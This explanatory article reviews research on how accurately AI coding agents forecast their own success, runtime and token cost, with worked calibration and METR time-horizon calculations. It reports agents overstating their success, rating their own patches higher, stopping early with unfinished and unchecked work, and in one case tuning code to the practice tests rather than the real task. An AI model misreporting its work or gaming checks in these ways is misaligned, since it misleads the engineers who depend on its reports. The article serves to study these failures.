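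Even a high AUROC during a run can be misleading. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) notes that a forecast can rank attempts correctly because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because of how far along the run is. He examined recorded runs of a small 2024 model in three simulated environments, including household chores and online shopping. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58. A formula based only on the step number and the length of the model's output, neither of which measures the quality of the work, scored between 0.79 and 0.86. It probably does well because failed attempts tend to take more steps, so a high step number suggests failure.

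Current agents are far more capable than this model, but the same measurement problem applies to them. If an agent's confidence falls as the steps add up, the engineer may learn little more from it than from a step counter.

The forecast she needs also depends on her decision. A forecast that separates easy bugs from hard ones is enough for choosing which bugs to delegate, but to decide whether to stop an attempt and start again, she needs one that separates good attempts from bad attempts at the same bug. Hathidara trained the small model to forecast better and found that it could then recognise, from its first step, tasks that it would fail. It still had trouble telling a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task.

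### After the work

Surprisingly, reading the finished patch did not clearly help any of the models forecast success in the SWE-bench Pro study. Forecasts made after the work had an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude, each lower than the same model's AUROC before the work. The confidence intervals overlap so much that none of these differences is significant on its own.

The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all stages and models, 62% of forecasts for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of forecasts for successful attempts put it below 30%. A principal who relied on such forecasts would seldom reject good work but would accept a lot of bad work.

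One task, adding a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, shows how this can happen. Before the work, the forecasting agent gave a 45% chance of success. It named the main risk as needing the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath the browser, with no outside reference to check it against. After the work, the agent that read the patch listed what it added, judged that the logic seemed sound, and gave an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

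Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention to how the solution looks and away from how hard the task is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why this leads to overconfidence. It can be written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds after seeing the patch = odds before × P(plausible patch | success) / P(plausible patch | failure)

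The patch is evidence of success only to the extent that correct patches look plausible more often than wrong ones do. Suppose an agent fixes 35% of bugs like this one, and that 95% of its correct patches look plausible, but so do 90% of its wrong ones. Seeing a plausible patch should raise the chance of success from 35% to only 36%. A reviewer who wrongly assumes that just 20% of wrong patches look plausible would put the chance at 72%. These proportions are invented, but the reviewer's mistake would produce about as much overconfidence as GPT showed in its reviews.

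Language models are very good at writing code that looks right, so wrong patches will often look plausible. A reviewer built on the same model is likely to share the misunderstanding that produced the error. In the checkout example, the agent misread a currency rule in every run. Another run of the model reviewing the patch may misread the rule in the same way and approve the code because it matches that misreading. A check adds information only if wrong patches fail it more often than correct ones do, and a review by the same model may not meet that condition.

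Another possible explanation is that models favour their own work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches. GPT gave its own patches an average chance of success of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT did succeed more often over the full 100 tasks. Favouritism cannot be the main cause, because all four averages were too high, including those for the other model's patches.

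A reviewer who sees only the patch also misses the trouble that went into it. Claude's average forecast of success was 17% three quarters of the way through the work, when it could read about every false start, and 61% when it read only the task and the finished patch. Claude was no better at picking out failures when it gave the lower forecasts, so the history of the attempt didn't help it much. But the jump suggests that a tidy result can be very reassuring.

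People seem to learn somewhat more from doing a task, though not always. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots to predict how many questions they would get right, and afterwards to estimate how many they had. In one study they had to recognise 20 quick sketches, as in Pictionary. In another they answered 22 two-option trivia questions.

| Average number correct | Predicted before | Estimated after | Actual |
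|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches (20)** | | | |
| People | 13.1 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.9 |
| **Trivia (22)** | | | |
| People | 11.2 | 9.7 | 11.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 16.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 13.2 |

Gemini recognised fewer than one in 20 of the sketches, yet it was more confident after the game than before. ChatGPT's predictions before the game were more accurate than people's, even though the group averages look alike. Its predictions missed the actual score by an average of 1.5 sketches, whether too high or too low, while people's missed by 3. After the game, ChatGPT's estimates were less accurate than people's, missing by 3.7 sketches compared with 2.4.

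The results are mixed on whether people or chatbots were better at adjusting their expectations afterwards. Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article for Carnegie Mellon University, that only the people appeared able to do so. But on the trivia questions, both Claude models' estimates improved, while people became so pessimistic that they thought they had done worse than someone tossing a coin. In a further study of 30 questions about life at an unnamed university, Claude Haiku's estimates improved again and a newer Claude Sonnet's got worse. People's estimates improved slightly, but that could have been chance.

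Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on the experience of doing a task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots probably cannot. A coding agent's log, which records every failed command, is a partial substitute, but the forecasts agents made while working suggest that they make little use of it.

Agents also make an implicit forecast when they stop before time runs out, because stopping suggests that the work is done. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes tests of 17 models on long command-line jobs, with runs averaging 89 minutes. On average, the models completed only 6.4% of the jobs. Many attempts ran out of time, but agents that chose to stop early had often left the job unfinished and failed to check their work properly. Engineers should not assume that an agent has succeeded because it has stopped.

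### Models from late 2026

The best evidence on current models comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), which gave fourteen models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The models included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and the tasks ranged from speeding up a database to designing an electric aircraft. Each solution got a score between 0, for the starting point the agent received, and 100, for an estimate of the best attainable result, and there was no pass mark. Agents could develop and test their solutions on practice cases, but their score depended on hidden cases.

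The researchers then gave each model the log of each of its runs and asked it to forecast the hidden score. All fourteen models forecast too high, by 21 points on average. For each run, the model also gave a range with a stated 80% chance of containing the score. The score fell within the range in only 55% of runs and below it in 44%.

The models mainly misjudged how well their work would carry over to new cases. Solutions scored 18 points higher on the practice cases than on the hidden ones, but the models expected a difference of only 5.5 points. Even when a model knew its practice score, it overestimated the hidden score by 18.5 points. One software solution in seven passed every practice check and scored zero on the hidden cases. A good practice score can reassure an agent in the same way as a plausible patch, because the agent has been adjusting its work to do well on those cases.

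GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, had to make a version of the Python programming language run faster. It sped up the practice programs rather than the language itself, and judged its success on the same programs. Gemini 4 Argon had to reconstruct machine parts from drawings. Its best attempt reproduced two of the example parts perfectly but scored 14% and zero on two hidden parts of the same kinds.

More checking of the same sort did not help. Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour on finished work and told some of them to test every change on the practice cases, keeping the original if nothing did better. These agents resubmitted their original work in 18% of runs, compared with 3% for agents without the instruction, but their scores were no better. In half of the original runs, the agent had warned that its work might not carry over to new cases, yet the forecasts for those runs were just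 as inflated as the rest. An engineer who reads such a warning should not assume that the agent has allowed for it in its forecast.

The forecasts were more useful for comparing attempts. Each model attempted each task eight times. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast achieved 41% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved, and choosing by practice score achieved 50%. So if the engineer has several patches from the same agent, its forecasts can help her choose between them, though they will probably overstate how good the chosen patch is.

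GPT-5.5, released earlier in 2026, showed errors of a similar size. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) compares the model's stated chance of success with its results on 46 command-line tasks. It uses expected calibration error, which groups forecasts with similar probabilities and averages the gap between the stated probability and the success rate across the groups. GPT-5.5 with its initial software had an average gap of about 19 percentage points. Unlike the measure of overconfidence, expected calibration error does not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

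The testing firm Artificial Analysis has also recently measured how often models guess instead of admitting that they do not know a fact. It reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, it reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

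These rates concern facts, not tasks, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Gemini 4 Argon had by far the lowest guessing rate of the four, but on the engineering tasks it overestimated its scores by 40 points, more than any of the other thirteen models. Forecasting whether a program will work on new data requires a model to imagine cases it has not seen, while declining to guess at a date only requires it to notice a gap in its memory. The engineer should not trust an agent's 70% just because the underlying model is good at admitting ignorance.

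Current models are sometimes underconfident. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model set a threshold and stated the probability that the result would pass it. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave probabilities that were too high on average, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low.

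The forecasts were more accurate than a simple rule that gave every experiment the pass rate from the other papers, with a Brier score of 0.192 compared with 0.240. But as in the coding studies, more information did not measurably improve the forecasts. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the written proposals, forecast about as well as the agent that had also read the code and searched the literature.

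These models were predicting the results of experiments that another agent would run, rather than their own success. They also chose their own thresholds, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set stricter tests. Among experiments that reviewers judged sound, 25% of those two models' experiments passed, compared with 52% for the two Claude models. Some of the difference in overconfidence may therefore come from how hard the tests were to pass.

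The same caution applies to the other studies. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading model already did well, and the agents in the SWE-bench Pro study failed about two thirds or more of their tasks. An agent that gives every task a 70% chance of success is 40 points overconfident on tasks it completes 30% of the time and 20 points underconfident on tasks it completes 90% of the time. The engineer therefore cannot correct her agent's 70% by subtracting 21 points, or any other average from a benchmark, unless the benchmark's tasks are about as hard for the agent as her own.

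## Judging a stated time or cost

The engineer planned her release around a forecast of "20 minutes". Agents usually overstate their chance of succeeding, but current agents finish sooner than they forecast more often than they finish later. They tend to underestimate cost.

### Forecasts of time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested current models' time forecasts with AgentTime, a collection of 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The tasks range from exam questions that an agent can answer in under a minute to programming or research jobs that can take it hours. The researchers asked each agent, "How long will it take you to complete this task?" In a separate session, the agent did the task with no time limit while being timed by a clock it couldn't access. Had both steps been in the same session, an agent that had just written "20 minutes" might have sped up or slowed down to match.

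| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too long | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median runtime | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Typical miss, in either direction | 3.8× | 2.9× | 2.6× |
| Average bias (forecast ÷ runtime) | about 3× | 1.4× | 1.3× |

A forecast of 20 minutes is off by a factor of two whether the job takes 10 minutes or 40. The typical miss is the geometric mean of these factors, which limits the effect of any one extreme forecast, such as Astra's longest, 80 hours. The average bias is also a geometric mean, but in it forecasts that are too long offset those that are too short.

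Sol has a strong upward bias, so dividing its forecasts by three would help, though many would still be far off. Fable and Astra have little bias, but their forecasts still miss by a factor of almost three because some are too high and others too low. Dividing Fable's forecasts by 1.3 to correct its small bias would hardly improve them.

The engineer cares most about overruns, and the averages in the table show roughly how bad these are. Take the natural logarithm of forecast ÷ runtime for each task. The typical miss comes from the average size of these logarithms and the bias from their average with the sign kept, so half the difference between the two comes from the overruns. For Fable this is

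½ × (ln 2.6 − ln 1.3) ≈ 0.35

Fable took at least as long as it had forecast on 37% of tasks. Dividing 0.35 by 0.37 gives about 0.94, the natural logarithm of about 2.5, so when Fable overran, it typically took about two and a half times as long as forecast. The same calculation gives about 2 for Sol and 3 for Astra. If the engineer's agent forecast her bug as well as Fable forecast these tasks, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that the fix took longer than the stated 20 minutes, and in that case it would typically take about 50 minutes.

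### A steady bias or a flat guess

An average can hide whether an agent can tell a long job from a short one. Suppose two forecasters predict the runtime of the same three jobs.

| True runtime | Forecaster C | Forecaster D |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80 minutes | 240 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Average bias | 3× | 3× |
| Slope | 1 | 0 |

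C and D have the same average bias, but C's forecasts become exact when the engineer divides them by three. Dividing D's forecasts by three gives 20 minutes for every job, which is four times what the shortest job takes and a quarter of what the longest takes.

The slope in the last row separates these cases. It is the β in a line fitted to the logarithms of the forecasts and the runtimes:

log(forecast) = α + β × log(runtime) + error

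If one job takes ten times as long as another, the line predicts a forecast 10^β times as long. When the slope β is 1, forecasts grow in proportion to runtime and any steady bias appears in α. When β is 0, forecasts don't vary with runtime.

On AgentTime's tasks, the slope was 0.89 for Sol and Fable and 1.12 for Astra. This means that when a job took ten times as long, the forecast was about 8 times as long for Sol and Fable and about 13 times as long for Astra. A slope slightly below 1 isn't necessarily a fault. Some runs take longer than usual by chance, and even an agent that forecast the usual runtime perfectly couldn't foresee this, so its fitted slope would still be below 1.

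Earlier agents came much closer to guessing the same time for every job. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rebuild programs from their compiled versions and documentation, and state a time before they began. Opus forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and took 17.5. Both models guessed about an hour and a half for most jobs, and the slopes were 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. Opus's runs happened to average about that long, and 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, compared with 1% of GPT-5.5's. On jobs that Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as inflated as GPT-5.5's.

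Newer models may have improved, but the two studies also used different tasks. AgentTime mixes exam questions with research projects, so an agent can get a slope near 1 just by recognising what kind of task it has. The rebuilding jobs were all of one kind. An engineer who wants to know which of ten bugs will take longest is also comparing similar tasks, so a good slope on a mixed collection may not carry over to her bugs.

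In another preliminary study, giving Claude Opus 5 and Sol more information did not consistently make either model's forecasts more accurate. They forecast similar rebuilding jobs from the task description alone, then with the documentation, and then with the chance to try the program out. Sol's forecasts became longer.

### Short tasks and human timescales

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested older models on 68 much shorter tasks, from writing a "hello world" program to writing a long essay. Most of the tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Overestimating time is common among models but not universal. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated it, with median forecasts of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and their forecasts had no significant correlation with how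 long the tasks took.

The models were much better at ordering tasks by how long they would take. When Garikaparthi picked pairs at random, the models nearly always identified the longer task, because it often took two to four times as long as the other. On 26 pairs chosen to be hard, they were right only 46% to 58% of the time. In 11 of those pairs, the task that looked harder was quicker. For example, programming a type of data store, labelled hard, took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled medium took 10.1 seconds.

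GPT-5 got only two of these 11 pairs right. Random guessing would produce a score that low about 3% of the time, so with four models tested, this is weak evidence that GPT-5 did worse than chance. The result still suggests that models judge how long a task takes by how hard it looks. It doesn't show that they are bad at ordering real jobs, because engineers seldom need to distinguish a nine-second task from a ten-second one.

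GPT-5's forecasts were more accurate at higher reasoning effort. Its median forecast was 7.8 times the actual time at minimal effort and 3.8 times at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes this to the longer runs at high effort, which came closer to the times a person might need, so the improvement probably doesn't reflect better forecasting. Opus 4.8 similarly seemed well calibrated because it worked slowly.

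The agents distinguish between themselves and people when forecasting how long a task will take. Over 4,100 sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's forecasts were about four times as long for a human as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" in the question changed the forecasts by only around 10%.

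The agents expected to be no faster than people on short tasks and about ten times as fast on long ones. The main exception was work that requires clicking around a computer desktop, which they expected people to do faster. Fable forecast that rebuilding a fast version of the programming language Lua, a large job, would take it 480 minutes and a human 240,000 minutes, or about two years of full-time work.

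The engineer should therefore ask how long the job will take the agent. If she asks "How long does a bug like this take?", the agent may estimate a human programmer's time, which could be several times longer than the time it would forecast for itself.

### Estimates after the fact

A timer can show how long a finished job took, but it is still useful to ask the agent. An agent that does not know how much time has passed cannot warn the engineer at 2.15 that it is running late.

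Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long it had taken on finished runs of 23 tasks. The agents were almost exactly right when they had a tool that reported the elapsed time. They still did well without it, because their logs contained many clues, such as file dates and messages like "Finished in 2.34s". When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, Sol's typical miss rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Exam questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra. With those questions excluded, the typical miss was a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

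The agents may have estimated these times partly from the length of the log. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed six older models pairs of chatbot replies and asked which had taken longer to generate. Without timestamps, the models chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time, mostly by comparing the lengths of the replies. When the researchers added timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time, the two smallest models got fewer than half of the pairs right, while two models trained to reason at length got at least 98% right.

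In a preliminary AgentTime study, the number of visible events in a run's log tracked its runtime about as well as the agent's own estimate did. For runs in Claude Code, the event count had a correlation of 0.91 with runtime, compared with 0.86 for the estimates. For runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.48.

Without a clock or timestamps, an agent can badly misjudge how long it has worked. GPT-4o's answers to Garikaparthi gave a time of 30 seconds for jobs that had run for ten minutes. A clock would prevent such errors, but it doesn't make an agent good at forecasting. Astra typically came within a factor of 1.18 of the target when told how long to work, but missed by a factor of 2.9 when forecasting how long it would need.

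### Forecasts of cost

An agent's bill is hard to predict because of how agents use tokens. At each step, the model receives the whole history of the job again, including every file it has opened and every error message. If each step adds k tokens to that history, the total input over n steps is

k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1)/2

With 2,000 new tokens per step, a 20-step job uses 420,000 input tokens and a 40-step job uses 1.64 million. Twice as many steps means almost four times as many tokens. Providers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading was still the largest part of the bill at every stage of the work, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*

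That study asked eight models to forecast their token use on 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Each model could search the code and run existing tests before it answered, but could not write a repair. The researchers compared its forecasts with its average use over four real attempts.

The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which accounts for about 15% of the variation between tasks. All eight models forecast too few tokens. Their forecasts of input tokens were especially poor and stayed within a narrow range even when actual use ran into the millions, much like Forecaster D's flat guess.

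The instructions included a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have pulled the forecasts toward that figure. When the researchers removed it, only two models still followed the instructions reliably. Their forecasts fell further below actual use, and the correlations dropped to between 0.12 and 0.21. The example had made the forecasts more accurate, so it cannot explain why they were too low.

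Some of the error is unavoidable because the same task can take very different amounts of work from one run to the next. On average, the most expensive of a model's four attempts at the same repair cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task. Human experts' difficulty ratings also predicted token use poorly. Among repairs that experts expected to take over an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average repair that they expected to take less than 15 minutes. But random variation would make forecasts too high about as often as too low, so it does not explain why every model underestimated.

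The forecast itself can also be expensive. Forecasting cost more than twice as much as the repair with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, about a third as much with Sonnet 4.5, and less than 6% as much with GPT-5.2. An engineer who wants to know what a repair will cost should not buy a forecast that costs more than the repair.

### Forecasts of the remaining cost

A forecast made before the work starts cannot reflect what happens during it. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked for a new forecast after every step. They recorded five models doing four kinds of task: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require several web-style searches, software repairs, and a simulated business that has to manage money, time and warehouse space. They then replayed each recording to the same model, stopping after each step. At each stop, the model had to give a range for the resources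 it still needed, or answer "impossible" if it could no longer finish within its budget.

If the job did succeed, a range scored points only if it contained the true figure, and narrower ranges scored more:

score = 1 − (width of the range ÷ amount actually needed)

If the agent still needs 1,000 tokens, a predicted range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. A range of 900 to 950 scores 0 because it doesn't include 1,000.

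On software repairs, the ranges contained the true figure between 7% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. The best result on any kind of task was 50%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro in the business simulation. The models were told to keep their ranges as narrow as possible and had no target for accuracy, such as being right 80% of the time. That could account for some of the misses, but it would not explain why, for every model on every kind of task, the true figure lay above the range more often than below it.

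How well a model did a task was only weakly related to how well it forecast the resources the task would take. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, at 76%, but its forecast ranges contained the true figure only 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the business simulation, Lin and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with a simple formula, which assumed that each remaining step would use as much as the average step so far. The models mostly did better than the formula for warehouse space, especially early on, but had no clear advantage for money.

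The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, stopping a run as soon as the model answered "impossible" would have saved a lot of tokens.

| | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
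|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of answers during successful runs that were "impossible". Acting on those answers would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

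These savings are surprising, given how late the models detect failure. One reason for them is that a single answer of "impossible" stops a run, and the models had many chances to give that answer. A model with a one-in-five chance of giving it at each step would stop about two thirds of failing runs within five steps. The business simulation may also make the savings look larger than they would be on other tasks. Lin and colleagues made half of its challenges unreachable, sometimes by setting a target far too high, and a model could detect some of these from the start. Savings were close to zero on the search questions, where runs were short.

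The engineer would also have to pay for the questions. Lin and colleagues asked them in replays, so the savings apparently leave out the tokens that the models used to answer. If the engineer asks after every step of a long job, the model has to process the job's history each time.

Training improved the forecasts unevenly. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the box-pushing puzzle, first with correct answers and then by rewarding good forecasts. The first stage alone raised its accuracy at judging whether it could still finish the puzzle from 26% to about 90%. The share of its ranges that contained the true figure rose from 11% before training to 47% after both stages. With separate training on other tasks, that share rose to 57% for search questions and 79% for the cost of running the business, but it was zero for software repairs.

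A trained model can also include the true figure just by giving wider ranges. One version's ranges included it more than 90% of the time on the puzzle, but the middle of the range was typically off by 170%. A range as wide as $1 to $20 doesn't help the engineer decide whether to spend $5.

### Why the errors point in opposite directions

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a mistake psychologists call the planning fallacy, which Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross investigated in 1994. A common explanation is that people imagine the job going to plan and overlook how long similar jobs have taken them. Agents seem to underestimate the tokens they will use and overestimate their chance of success, but many overestimate how long a task will take.

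One possible reason agents overestimate their time is that they start from human timescales. The text that models learn from contains much more about how long work takes people than about how long it takes agents. An agent may adjust for its own speed, as Fable and Sol did when they forecast a third or a quarter of the human time, but not by enough. People do not measure their work in tokens, so a model has no similarly high human figure to start from when it forecasts token use.

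A single plan could then produce both errors. Suppose an agent expects to fix a bug in 20 steps of a minute each, but needs 40 steps of ten seconds each because its first repair fails. It forecasts 20 minutes and takes under seven, so its forecast is three times the actual time. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history it rereads each time, the agent also expects to use 420,000 input tokens but uses 1.64 million. An agent that does not foresee the failed repair will probably also overstate its chance of success.

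No published experiment has tested this explanation directly. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that agents may learn how long tools take from timestamps in their training data, or may make assumptions about how fast they generate text, but say their experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The results of six longer jobs in Garikaparthi's study fit the idea that agents fail to foresee trouble. GPT-5 completed all six, none in much more than a minute, and its forecasts were 6 to 26 times too long. GPT-4o completed only two. Four of its runs lasted about ten minutes, and its forecasts were too short for three of those.

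Agents could also seem to overestimate time because they stop too soon. AgentTime's timer measured how long an agent worked, whether or not it succeeded. An agent that correctly forecasts an hour for a complete repair will appear to have overestimated if it gives up after 20 minutes. Stopping early may explain some of the overestimation on difficult jobs, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In an earlier AgentTime study, forecasts were most inflated for the shortest tasks, which agents can usually finish.

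The studies of time and cost also used different models and tasks, which could explain part of the contrast. But one agent can be both too pessimistic and too optimistic about the same jobs. In the rebuilding study, GPT-5.5's time forecasts were about four times too long, yet after finishing, it overestimated its score by an average of 20 percentage points. Opus 4.8 overestimated its score by about as much, but Opus 5 usually rated its work more than ten points too low.

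If the engineer's agent makes the more common errors, it may stop well before its 20 minutes are up, cost more than it forecast, and leave the page still rejecting cards. Stopping early helps her only if she tests the page straight away. She would then have time before half past two to restart the agent or, if she hasn't already sent her colleague home, ask him for help.

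## Checking a forecast against the length of the task

Before the engineer relies on a stated 70% chance of success, she can compare it with how often agents succeed at jobs of a similar size. Her own records would be the best source, but they may include only a few comparable bugs. A possible substitute is data from METR, a research non-profit, which measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR reports the result as a time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%.

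### How METR measures a time horizon

The length of a task is the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR hires skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each of the 228 tasks in METR's 2026 collection. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

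METR then runs the agent on each task six times and scores each run automatically as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when success is plotted against the logarithm of task length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply the chance falls. The term (t/h)^β is the odds of failure. When t equals h, these odds are 1 and the chance of success is 50%.

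An eight-hour horizon describes how hard a task the agent can do, though people often take it to mean that the agent can work for eight hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the engineer cannot use a horizon to predict whether her page will work in 20 minutes. Small jobs also don't add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

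To use the curve, the engineer has to estimate how long her bug would take a skilled person who is new to the code. METR's professionals had never seen the code before, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. If a skilled newcomer would need two hours, she should use that figure, even though her colleague might fix the bug in 20 minutes because he wrote the checkout page.

### From eight hours to two minutes

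Suppose her agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. These two figures determine the whole curve. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any chance of success p, as METR shows:

length = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, the bracket is 1/4, so 1.5 = 8 × (1/4)^(1/β). Taking logarithms gives

β = ln 4 / ln(8/1.5) ≈ 0.83

With this slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For p = 99%, the bracketed term is 1/99, so the length is 8 × (1/99)^(1/0.83) ≈ 0.031 hours, or about 2 minutes.

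| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 70% | 2.9 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 34 minutes |
| 95% | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes |

If the bug would take a newcomer two hours, the curve gives a 76% chance of success, and the agent's 70% looks reasonable. If it would take 24 hours, the curve gives 29%, and she should ask what makes this bug so much easier than others that take as long.

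The check is rough because people are bad at estimating how long tasks take. When METR compared estimated lengths with measured ones, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the truth. If the engineer's two-hour estimate is equally uncertain, the true length could easily be anywhere from 30 minutes to 8 hours, which would put the chance of success between 91% and 50%. She could still catch an agent that claims a 99% chance on every bug, but she couldn't tell whether a 70% forecast was accurate.

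### Why nobody should rely on the two minutes

The 99% figure comes from extending a curve far beyond the points used to fit it, so it depends heavily on the choice of curve. One alternative METR tested, a Weibull survival curve, predicted success on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve. Drawn through the same points at 8 hours and 1.5 hours, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon of just under one minute, half the logistic figure.

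Agents also sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, so METR tried a version of the logistic curve that never rises above 99.5%, a ceiling loosely based on how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks. If an agent's true ceiling were 98.5%, it would not have a 99% chance of success on any task, however short.

The curve may have the wrong shape for short tasks too. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. In the example, the logistic curve predicts that the chance of success will rise from 91% to 99% if the engineer cuts a half-hour job down to two minutes. Given Nguyen and Fithian's findings, she might not get most of that increase.

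METR could settle the matter by measuring 99% horizons directly, but it estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole 2026 collection contained. Nearly all of the tasks would also have to be free of mistakes. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would succeed only 98% of the time, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR therefore publishes horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%.

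Even so, the example should worry anyone who wants an agent's forecasts to be as reliable as a conscientious person's promises. To raise the chance of success from 50% to 80%, the engineer has to choose jobs about a fifth as long, and to reach 99% she has to choose jobs about a fiftieth as long as those. An agent that can do a day's work half the time may deserve the trust we give such promises only for jobs a person could finish in the time it takes to explain them.

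Cutting a large job into small pieces does not by itself make it more reliable. An eight-hour job contains 240 two-minute pieces, and if each has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 9%. Smaller pieces help if somebody can check each one and have the failed ones redone, because the checking makes the job more reliable.

The limit may rise quickly. METR expects higher-reliability horizons to grow about as fast as the ones it publishes, which have recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, the 99% horizon in the example would reach 1.5 hours in a little under two years. This estimate extrapolates both the curve behind the 99% horizon and the recent growth trend.

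### What the curve hides

A 50% chance at the horizon could mean that the agent succeeds half the time on every task of that length, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. METR found a mix of the two for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

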